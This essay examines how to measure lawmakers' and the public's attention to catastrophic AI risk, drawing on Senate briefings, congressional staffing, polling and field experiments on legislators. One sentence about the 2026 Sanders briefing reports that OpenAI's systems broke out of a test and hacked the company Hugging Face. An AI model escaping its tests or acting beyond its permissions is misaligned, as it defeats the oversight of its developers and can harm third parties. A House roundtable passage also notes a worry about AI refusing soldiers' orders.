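In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, ran nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with company heads, academics and campaigners. More than 60 senators attended the first, on 13 September, to hear guests such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. This was probably the largest group of senators ever to hear a discussion of AI together. They could not question the guests directly, because Schumer moderated and asked them to submit questions in writing.

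Attendance is still an ambiguous measure. Some of the 60 may have come for the famous guests. Josh Hawley refused to go, saying the Senate should not take private advice from technology monopolies. An attendance list would have shown him as absent, although he was one of the Senate's most active members on AI. He was then working with Richard Blumenthal on a plan to license advanced AI, and the two later wrote the bill to test such systems. The forums ended with a policy "roadmap" in May 2024 that left legislation to the committees, and Congress passed no broad AI law that year.

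Bernie Sanders's briefing of 16 September 2026 had a much narrower subject. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported beforehand that he had written to all senators about the "extraordinary dangers" of AI and invited them to a private one-hour session. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who now warns about the technology; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated how OpenAI's systems broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that no AI company was due to speak. Senators who attended were therefore choosing to hear about catastrophic risk in particular, so their attendance is more informative than attendance at Schumer's forums.

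Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, confirmed that the briefing took place and was bipartisan, but no attendance figure seems to be public. Less than two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that negotiations had stalled and that senators might fail to introduce a joint bill before the election. By then, disagreement about what to do was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of information.

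Legislators counted as having attended a briefing on AI may also have had quite different dangers in mind. During the war with Iran, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives and academics for a quiet roundtable, which the Office of Rep. Min has publicised. One member asked about pornographic images, another worried that an AI system might refuse, for moral reasons, to let soldiers kill, and a third brought up the technology's energy use.

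### What staff do

Legislators rely on staff to tell them what a bill would do and whom to listen to. García Martínez reports that British MPs often have only two to five staff, who also deal with constituents' problems. This may be why 126 of ControlAI's 140 first briefings in Britain were with the politicians themselves. Congressional offices are larger, and the group reached them mostly through staff, briefing 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices in about nine months. American legislators are therefore likely to get their first impression of catastrophic AI risk from an aide's summary. In British departments, civil servants write the advice that ministers read, while special advisers judge the politics and often help decide which papers and visitors reach the minister.

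*What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) is a first-hand account of this work. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on NASA's Mars rovers, advised Senator Mark Kelly in 2023–24. She analysed AI bills, met companies and federal agencies, looked for partners in the other party and taught colleagues to use AI. She also covered aviation and space. An expert can greatly improve what an office does about AI, but the senator still decides what the office works on. When Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI laws, Kelly chose which to pursue. One became a bill to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do, which Kelly introduced with the Republican Mike Rounds in July 2024.

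Research on Congress in general suggests that good staff help legislators get things done. Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and colleagues (2020), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, matched House members' staff records with a score for how far their bills got and how important those bills were. Members with more experienced legislative staff tended to score higher, perhaps partly because effective members attract experienced staff. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) partly addressed this problem by following senior staff as they moved between offices. Members who had employed the same people were more alike in their voting and effectiveness than other members were. This is better evidence that staff carry skills and views with them, though members may also hire people from offices like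 their own.

Neither study measured technical knowledge. An experienced aide who can get a bill through committee but knows little about machine learning might achieve more on AI than a brilliant engineer who is new to Capitol Hill. An office that wants to write a workable testing law needs both legislative and technical knowledge.

### Counting experts

The simplest measure of expertise is the number of technical degrees among legislators and their staff. But a computer science degree from 1990 does not qualify anyone to judge whether a safety test is sound, and some of the best-informed aides trained as lawyers. Counting fellows, the specialists whom outside programmes place in government for a year or two, comes closer to measuring current knowledge. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) assembled a special group of six AI fellows for 2023–24. Wagstaff, one of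 the six, interviewed on 15 August 2023 and flew to Washington on 30 August.

She also reports that AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Unfilled openings are a useful sign of demand, since an office that asks for a scientist is prepared to make room for one. But this figure covers every field of science, and some offices may ask for a fellow only because the help is free, since they don't pay most fellows' salaries.

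Specialist agencies hold most of a government's expertise on advanced AI. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission. The figures are not comparable because the European total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and some of the office's units promote AI research and innovation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was much smaller that year. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* called it a "crucial hub for technical AI expertise within the government" and praised its assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek. That assessment dealt with national security and competition, so a headcount for CAISI would overstate how many people were studying catastrophic risk.

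Headcounts also don't show who has left. The American centre lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2025, a few months before the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has also left. Sobel quotes his view that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. A new recruit would keep the institute's headcount the same, but ministers would get advice from someone with less experience and perhaps a different view of the danger. A better measure would record how many senior technical staff have stayed for at least two years and how often they brief ministers.

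### Who pays for the experts

The shortage of experts lets outside funders pay for expert staff, which caused a dispute in 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon, described a fellowship through which the Horizon Institute for Public Service paid AI specialists to work in federal agencies and in congressional offices that were shaping AI law. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy had spent heavily on work on catastrophic AI risk and had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

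Critics told Bordelon that the fellows could steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared the fellows would encourage licensing rules that only the biggest companies could afford to meet. Horizon replied that it takes no positions on policy and does not direct its fellows' work, which is up to the offices that host them. Open Philanthropy denied that it served the companies' interests and said it funded groups whose proposals the industry disliked.

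Horizon's reply addresses whether fellows are given instructions, but not how they are selected. A programme that gives its fellows complete freedom can still change the advice Congress gets if the people who apply worry about catastrophe more than other AI specialists do. But host offices also interview candidates and can turn them down. Researchers could test the fellows' influence by comparing bills and hearings from offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with those from similar offices that wanted one and did not get one. Without that comparison, critics can show that the fellows had access, but not that they changed what senators cared about.

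Industry money reached Congress by a similar route. In December 2023, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for the AAAS group of six. Wagstaff's main bill for Kelly, on consumer education, would have cost those companies little, but nothing in her account suggests that they influenced it. Congress could settle both disputes by paying for its own experts, as it did until it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

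### Putting the experts in one place

Congress can gather its AI expertise in one body instead of hiring an expert for every office. In 2024, the House set up a bipartisan task force on AI, chaired by Jay Obernolte. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) lists the task force's principles, which included protecting against AI's harms but also promoting innovation and moving in small steps. After months of studying AI, the task force's members did not conclude that Congress needed to act urgently.

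After the alarm of September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a special panel on a single subject. Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders, according to Solender, but their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to pursue it. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls for a panel of members from both chambers to focus on the danger of AI that automates AI research.

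A committee like this could hire a few people who understand the technology well, whereas forty offices might each have an aide who half understands it. The anonymous senior Democrat who wanted to leave the study of AI to such a committee had a sensible point about dividing the work. The same Democrat thought that Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher whose warning caused the alarm, was wrong, and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. For this member, a select committee was partly a way to avoid spending time on the subject.

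The main risk of pooling AI expertise in a select committee is that it would separate knowledge from agenda control. The House's select committee on China can investigate and hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor. A select committee on AI with the same limits would have expertise but very little control over legislation. The existing committees would keep that control while their own staff learned less about AI. Solender reports that some members were already unhappy that the new panel might intrude on their committees' territory. If leaders gave the panel the right to write bills, or put the chairs of the existing committees on it, the same members would have both knowledge and agenda control.

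### Informed people who disagree

Technical expertise is a poor guide to what legislators believe about AI risk, as Lieu and Obernolte show. Lieu trained in computer science and Obernolte in AI, so a count of technical degrees would score them the same. But Lieu signed a public statement on extinction risk and, by lgonza's account, was the only sitting legislator in the world who had done so when ControlAI began its campaign. Obernolte told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he spent a lot of time explaining to colleagues that AI's chief dangers would not come from "evil robots". More expertise in Congress would probably improve any AI laws it writes, but it could make members more or less worried about catastrophe, depending on which experts they hear and find convincing.

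Access to politicians is an equally poor guide to their priorities. Members of the European Parliament recorded 277 meetings on AI in 2023, at the height of the negotiations over the AI Act, but these made up only about 2% of all 12,924 meetings that year. In Britain, Luciana Berger, the peer who leads ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean both official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and serious investment in Britain's own AI industry. Even a politician who spends a great deal of time on catastrophic risk may want other things from AI policy, and may have to choose between them when a minister offers only one.

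## Surveys of the public and of officials

Pollsters can ask voters and officials about AI risk without waiting for them to raise the subject. They have asked the public many such questions. Surveys of officials are fewer and smaller, and most cover who should regulate AI or what Congress will pass, with little on catastrophe.

### What people say when asked

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, soon after the alarm in Congress. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports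 that about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Roughly as many said the same about protecting workers.

Neither question mentions catastrophe. A person may think AI is moving too fast because of deepfakes or electricity bills, and "human control" could mean a doctor checking a diagnosis. Respondents could also rate every goal on the list very important, since they did not have to choose among them.

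Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, comes closer to the subject. It found 38% of Americans very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined figure of 73% made the headline, but the 38% is probably a better guide to how many people take the danger seriously, because someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen.

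Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Both answers can include catastrophic risk, since humans using AI to cause harm could include a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. But the result suggests that much of the public's fear is about misuse, and a law against misuse might do little to stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control.

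### What people say unprompted

Gallup's monthly poll includes the best-known measure of salience in the United States. Its interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. The category closest to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is "Advancement of computers/technology", which could also include complaints about smartphones or social media. That category got 1% in September 2026.

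| Type of measure | Pollster and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" |
| Prompted | Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Unprompted | Gallup, September 2026 | The country's most important problem | 1% named computers or technology |

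The two kinds of measure are therefore 63 points apart using AP-NORC's figure and 72 points apart using Quinnipiac's. These gaps exaggerate the difference, because hardly any issue could reach 64% on Gallup's question. The leading answer in September, poor government and leadership, got 30%, and immigration got 10%. Comparing AI with other issues on the same question is more useful. Technology got 1%, the same as crime, abortion and the environment (including climate change). Governments have passed many laws on those three subjects, so a score of 1% does not mean that politicians will ignore an issue.

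Gallup might also count some concern about AI under other categories. An answer that AI is taking people's jobs, for example, could be counted under unemployment. But that category also had only 1% in September, so even if everyone in it meant AI, the total would be about 2%. A miscellaneous category for other non-economic problems had 5%, and a few of those answers might be about AI too.

Questions about the November election gave similar results. A Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults on 6–12 July 2026 found that most voters wanted candidates to talk about economic issues, especially prices (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*). At the end of October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

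A survey that asked the same people whether they worry about AI and which issue matters most to them could show how many of those who worry about AI also rank it first. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,623 US citizens on 20–23 November about their most important issue and about whether AI was advancing too quickly. If respondents choose their most important issue from a fixed list, the list must include AI for the comparison to work.

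### Whether the gap narrowed in 2026

Gallup's figures show no clear rise in salience up to September. The technology category reached 1% in April, August and September, and rounded to less than 1% in the other six months. These changes could easily be chance, because they depend on so few people. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults on 1–19 July, so 1% would be 12 of them, and the asterisk that Gallup prints for very small shares usually means fewer than six.

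When pollsters asked about AI directly, concern was also fairly steady. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. Workers' fears for their own jobs grew more. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

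The gap therefore does not seem to have narrowed by September. However, Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month, so it may have missed most of the reaction to the warnings from Anthropic's staff. AP-NORC did its interviews after the warnings. If the warnings raised salience, the increase would appear in polls from October onwards. A rise that disappeared by the new year would be weak evidence that the public could keep up pressure for as long as it takes to pass a law.

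The pattern in Europe is similar. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, though only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest.

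Another British survey asked people to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% of adults named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Naming AI requires more of respondents than agreeing with a pollster's suggestion, but the question already directs them to think about extinction, so it measures belief in the risk better than it measures salience.

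Internet searches are another unprompted measure, and they are closer to attention than poll answers are because searching takes some of a person's time. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after prominent public warnings and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. On this evidence, a present harm to a child led more people to look for information about regulation than years of warnings about extinction had.

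### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of AI-risk campaigns have often argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and disinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to see news headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its present harms, or its benefits, then measured how worried they were about each kind of risk.

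The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people were more concerned about present harms than about existential ones. The study used random assignment and a large sample, so it is good evidence against the idea that one fear displaces the other.

The experiments don't settle whether the same is true of politics, because leaders can take up only a few issues at a time. A minister who spends a month on superintelligence may have to put off a bill on discrimination, even though voters still care about both. The participants also saw the headlines only once, in a survey, which is much weaker exposure than months of news coverage.

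The results suggest that warnings about extinction would add to the public's demands without replacing any, and that voters would still want action on present harms first. Campaigners could therefore ask for laws that cover both kinds of risk without losing the people who care mainly about bias or disinformation. But a government that wanted to satisfy worried voters with little effort could address only the present harms.

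### Which messages make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents to find which themes had the most potential to mobilise people, whereas Hoes and Gilardi had measured how worried people were. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. The result supports the argument for starting with everyday harms, an approach the researchers already favoured.

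The two studies are compatible. A headline about extinction can make people more worried without making them want to act, perhaps because they don't see what they could do. Someone worried about a child's use of chatbots has obvious next steps, such as writing to a school or backing an age limit.

Many people who tell a pollster they would contact a politician never do. This gap between stated intentions and action could also differ by theme. A few people who fear extinction might give up their careers to campaign against it, while many who worry about jobs might only sign a petition. An average across 1,063 people would miss the first group, although people like them make up much of the existing movement. The test also predates the warnings of September 2026, which may have made extinction seem less remote.

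Worry about jobs and children would probably lead to laws on those subjects, and Congress seems readier to pass at least the ones on children than a federal framework for AI. In an April 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, 43% thought this Congress would probably pass protections for children online, but only 11% thought it would pass such a framework.

The autumn polls are consistent with broader public demand for AI regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. People may not think of testing laws on their own, but most support them when a pollster proposes them. Which laws the public supports may therefore depend on which ones politicians propose.

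### What officials say

The closest thing to a poll of senior officials on catastrophic risk is the survey in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It had 111 respondents, and the think tank's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) says they ranged from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals.

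The survey compared two numbers for each person, how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how much risk they were willing to accept. For a majority, the first number was at least as high as the second. This design has the advantage of showing whether people find the risk tolerable as well as how large they think it is. But it can put people with very different views in the same group:

| Hypothetical respondent | Estimated risk | Acceptable risk | At or above own limit? |
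|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | Yes |
| C | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| D | 15% | 20% | No |

Respondent D thinks a catastrophe is far more likely than A or B does, yet only D falls outside the majority. The result shows widespread discomfort, but readers can infer little from it about how likely these experts think a catastrophe is.

The survey's sample size could not keep its respondents from being overly biased in either direction, though the foreword says that was its purpose. A large group of volunteers can be as unrepresentative as a small one. The foreword also says that reaching the right verdict has not been enough to make institutions act. That would be expected if many of the people who reached it no longer run those institutions.

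Surveys of serving legislators are small too. One, on AI policy and partisanship, received responses from 129 US state legislators in 44 states, fewer than 2% of the country's roughly 7,400. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. If they were split evenly by party, each group would have about 65 legislators, and a difference between the parties of less than about 17 points could be due to chance. A survey of this size would detect a gap as large as the 22 points AP-NORC found between Democratic and Republican voters, but it might miss one half as large.

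There seems to be no published poll of British MPs on catastrophic AI risk. ControlAI's list of signatories is a poor substitute, because it contains only people who agreed.

### Congressional staff as stand-ins

Punchbowl News, a Washington news company, and the polling firm LSG regularly survey senior congressional staff. In April 2026, they asked staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterm elections (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

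| Issue | Staff who put it in voters' top three |
|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 93% |
| The economy | 74% |
| Health care | 37% |
| National security and foreign policy | 23% |
| Immigration | 18% |
| AI and data centres | 6% |

(The published table has at least one mistake. It gives crime 9% overall, but 2% among Democrats and 6% among Republicans.)

Similar shares of Democratic and Republican staff chose AI, 7% and 5%. The option included data centres, so some were probably thinking of electricity bills. Gallup's technology category got 1% in the same month. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but staff do not seem to have underestimated how highly voters ranked AI. If a member of Congress ignored AI that spring, it was probably not because they misread the public's priorities.

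Staff were also pessimistic about legislation. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) found that 11% expected a federal AI framework to pass, and 25% thought Congress would probably override state AI rules in 2026. These are forecasts, and an aide who wants a testing law may still expect it to fail.

Another survey, by CNCT Capitol Pulse, asked congressional aides who should regulate AI. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% wanted a mix of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties, and 37% wanted federal rules alone. The question was about federalism, so an aide could give either answer while dismissing catastrophic risk. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes the respondents as part of the workforce that drafts America's laws and puts the average age of the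 12,000 aides on Capitol Hill at 27. Many of these aides answer phones or manage schedules and have little to do with legislation.

Reports on surveys of congressional staff sometimes present the answers as legislators' views. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* uses a survey of senior staff to state what "most lawmakers" want. Some of the survey's questions do ask aides about the member they work for, such as how concerned the member was about tariffs. Aides can reasonably answer that question because most members have taken a public position on tariffs. But a member may never have expressed a view on losing control of AI, in which case the aide would have to guess. The survey also includes press secretaries, who may know more about what the member says about AI than about what the member thinks.

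### How well politicians know what voters want

Mass attention can influence politicians only through their beliefs about the public, which are often wrong. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 and compared their guesses about constituents' opinions on nine issues with estimates from polling. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were much further off. Later interviews with 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland showed the same bias.

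Staff make similar mistakes. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in Congress in 2016, asking about policies such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions. Most misjudged what their constituents wanted. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

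Both studies suggest that politicians learn about public opinion from the people they hear from. Broockman and Skovron point out that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators. British ministers' recorded meetings on AI were overwhelmingly with industry, so ministers might well underestimate how many voters want strict rules. In that case, public concern could be high for years without officials knowing, and showing them good local polling would be an inexpensive way to turn mass attention into elite attention.

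No published study seems to have tested this for AI, and there are reasons to doubt it would work the same way. The earlier studies covered old partisan disputes, on which "more conservative" has a clear meaning, whereas AI regulation has supporters and opponents in both parties. A politician who gets most of their AI news from the September alarm might even overestimate public support for a ban.

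The polls that researchers treat as the truth may also overstate how much support a policy would get in a vote. Surveys found support of 80% or more for background checks on gun sales, but when Maine and Nevada voted on the policy in 2016, Maine narrowly rejected it and Nevada passed it with just over 50%. Politicians who underestimated the support found in polls might have been predicting how people would vote after a hard-fought campaign. The 86% support for AI safety standards could shrink in the same way if opponents spent money telling voters that the rules would help China or raise prices.

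### Who does not answer

Only about one in ten of the senior staff whom Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues contacted took part, which is fairly typical for busy officials. A low response rate matters most when the survey's subject affects who replies. Suppose 250 of 1,000 officials are worried about catastrophic AI risk, and 18% of the worried ones answer a survey on it, compared with 6% of the rest. The researcher would get 45 replies from each group and conclude that half of officials were worried, when the true share was a quarter. Weighting the replies by party or seniority would not correct this unless worry varied with party or seniority.

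A survey about AI is especially likely to have this problem if a campaign group pays for it. Researchers can reduce the problem by putting one question on AI in a general survey of officials, so that officials decide whether to take part before they know the survey asks about AI.

No published survey seems to have put the same question about catastrophic AI risk to officials and to voters. Journalists sometimes compare a poll with government policy instead. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025), for example, reported that the British public wanted far stricter rules than its government. Such a comparison can show that policy differs from public opinion, but not whether ministers disagreed with the public, didn't know what it wanted, or agreed and had other priorities.

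A better survey could put Quinnipiac's question on human survival to voters, backbenchers and senior staff in the same month, and ask the politicians and staff to guess how voters had answered. It could also ask everyone to name the country's most important problem before mentioning AI. The survey would then measure separately whether the groups disagree, whether officials misjudge voters' views, and whether AI has low salience. A hundred replies from officials would give a margin of error of about ten points, enough to detect a large difference from voters if the replies were representative.

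Even this would not reach heads of government. A president or prime minister is very unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, and an honest answer could make the news if it leaked. There are also too few leaders for statistics to be of much use. Researchers could interview leaders' closest advisers after they leave office, when they can speak more freely, though by then some advisers' memories will have shifted to fit what happened next.

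## Field experiments on legislators

Politicians who accept a briefing on AI, such as those who met ControlAI, may already be worried about it. A field experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which legislators to contact.

Without random assignment, comparing legislators who received a briefing with those who did not can be very misleading. Suppose that 40 of 100 legislators would support an AI bill anyway, and that 30 of those 40 accept a briefing, compared with 10 of the other 60. Even if the briefing changes nobody's mind, 75% of the briefed legislators will support the bill, compared with 17% of the rest.

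Selection can also hide a real effect. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, explain that political donations will look more powerful than they are if donors give mostly to their allies, but may seem to achieve nothing if donors give mostly to legislators whose support is in doubt. Similarly, a campaigner who briefs only sceptics could do a lot of good and still have a poor record.

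Random assignment makes legislators who are assigned to a briefing similar, on average, to those who are not, including in their sympathies. Researchers usually compare the two full groups, even if some legislators never attended their briefing, because dropping the absentees could leave the groups with different sympathies. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

### Emails about AI

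Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They sent six versions at random. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, registered for a webinar for legislators that December, or attended it.

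Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. (Schiff and Schiff put the figure for stories at 30% in a later summary.) The economic and ethical versions raised engagement equally. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

These are relative increases, so the absolute increases are smaller. For example, if 20% of offices had engaged with the control message, expert information would have raised that to 25.6% and stories to 26.8%, or one more office for every 15 to 18 emails.

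A click is also a weak measure of a legislator's attention. It takes a second, an intern may do it, and the legislator may never hear about the email. Many offices don't open such emails at all. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that 46 per cent of about 3,000 state legislators opened none of the five science emails that researchers sent them in 2020.

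The emails about AI dealt with a wrongful arrest and rivalry with China, not extinction, and they went out about a year before ChatGPT appeared. An email about losing control of superintelligence might make legislators more curious, or it might look like spam. The advantage of stories may also be inconsistent. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials on substance use that also suggest stories help, but the recipients already championed the issue. In four trials on climate change, a plain email to US policymakers got more clicks than versions that used emotional language, striking numbers or appeals to what others were doing.

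*Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* (Senninger and Seeberg 2024) reports a Danish experiment that compared politicians' interest in facts with their interest in what voters think. About a month before the 2021 local elections, the researchers emailed 6,035 candidates, offering a short report on schools or climate change. They varied the email's description of the report's contents.

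| Content of the report | All candidates who clicked | Sitting councillors who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 26.9% | 28.9% |
| Public opinion | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Other parties' positions | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Media coverage | 23.2% | 18.9% |

Senninger and Seeberg had expected rival parties' positions to attract the most interest because the candidates were campaigning. Statistics and public opinion each attracted slightly more, at almost equal rates. The emails came from a university, which may have made the statistics more appealing. Most candidates who clicked did not download the report, so the experiment is better evidence of what politicians will look at briefly than of what they will read closely.

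### Briefings from staff and lobbyists

Face-to-face briefings take much more of a legislator's time. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested them while working as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group in an unnamed state legislature. The experiment included 76 legislators and 16 bills to help veterans. Zelizer picked four of the bills at random for each legislator and gave a one-on-one briefing on them, using a one-page report that explained the problem, the cost and the changes to the law. All 76 agreed to meet, and 74 received their briefing in person.

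The outcome was cosponsorship, which means formally adding one's name to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators reduced the gap to 5.0 points. The briefings apparently did more than remind legislators that the bills existed, because the effect was about as large for bills that later reached the floor, where everyone would have heard of them.

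One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, and the report on it was critical. Briefed legislators were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor that bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Each legislator was assigned four of the 16 bills, so only about 19 would have been briefed on this one, and the gap in voting amounts to roughly three legislators. Still, it is encouraging that the information could lower support as well as raise it.

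Briefings worked best on legislators who had often supported the bill's sponsor in the past and made hardly any difference to those least sympathetic to the sponsor. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), the journal version of the study, concludes that the information therefore polarised legislators. Briefings on AI risk might also polarise them.

Using a second experiment as well, Zelizer found that briefings also influenced legislators who shared an office suite with a briefed colleague. This indirect effect was nearly 80% as large as the direct one. It appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators asked a colleague when they had to decide how to vote. Officemates in that state were often friends from neighbouring districts, so the result is little help in judging whether backbenchers follow their leaders. But it gives some support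 to García Martínez's account of British MPs recruiting one another.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) then tested whether lobbyists could have the same influence, through four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators in person, and a legislative staffer gave the same information to others. The other three tested emails about college funding.

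| Date | Source of the information | Measure of support | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| March 2016 | Legislative staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| May 2016 | A college's lobbyist, by email | Tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| January 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% |
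| March 2018 | President of a trade association, by email | Tweets | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The staffer's figure is too high, because two popular bills happened to come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate an increase of about 4 points, close to Zelizer's result from the year before.

The evidence for a difference between the advocate and the staffer is weaker than the table suggests. The advocate's figure rests on 96 pairs of legislators and bills, and a rough calculation from the percentages gives an effect of anywhere between −10 and +4 points. He could have been nearly as persuasive as the staffer and still had this result by chance. If the difference is real, trust is the most natural explanation, because the advocate knew many of the legislators, met 22 of the 24 assigned to him and used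 the same material as the staffer. Legislators may have assumed that someone campaigning for a bill would leave out its faults.

The email experiments differed from the briefings in several other ways. In 2016 and 2017, the college's lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet in support of the funding but sent only some of them a research sheet. The comparison therefore tests the effect of the sheet, not the effect of lobbying itself. Tweets were also rare, and the 2016 percentages represent only about six tweets without the sheet and three with it. An email is easier to ignore than a visitor, and a legislator who decided to vote for the funding but didn't tweet would have been counted as unpersuaded.

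Sending the sheet in both years did not help. About 1% of the legislators who received it twice tweeted their support, compared with about 2% of those who never received it. CeSIA's head thinks officials need to hear a message several times. This result is weak evidence against that view, because both contacts came from the same lobbyist and the essay recommends several independent messengers.

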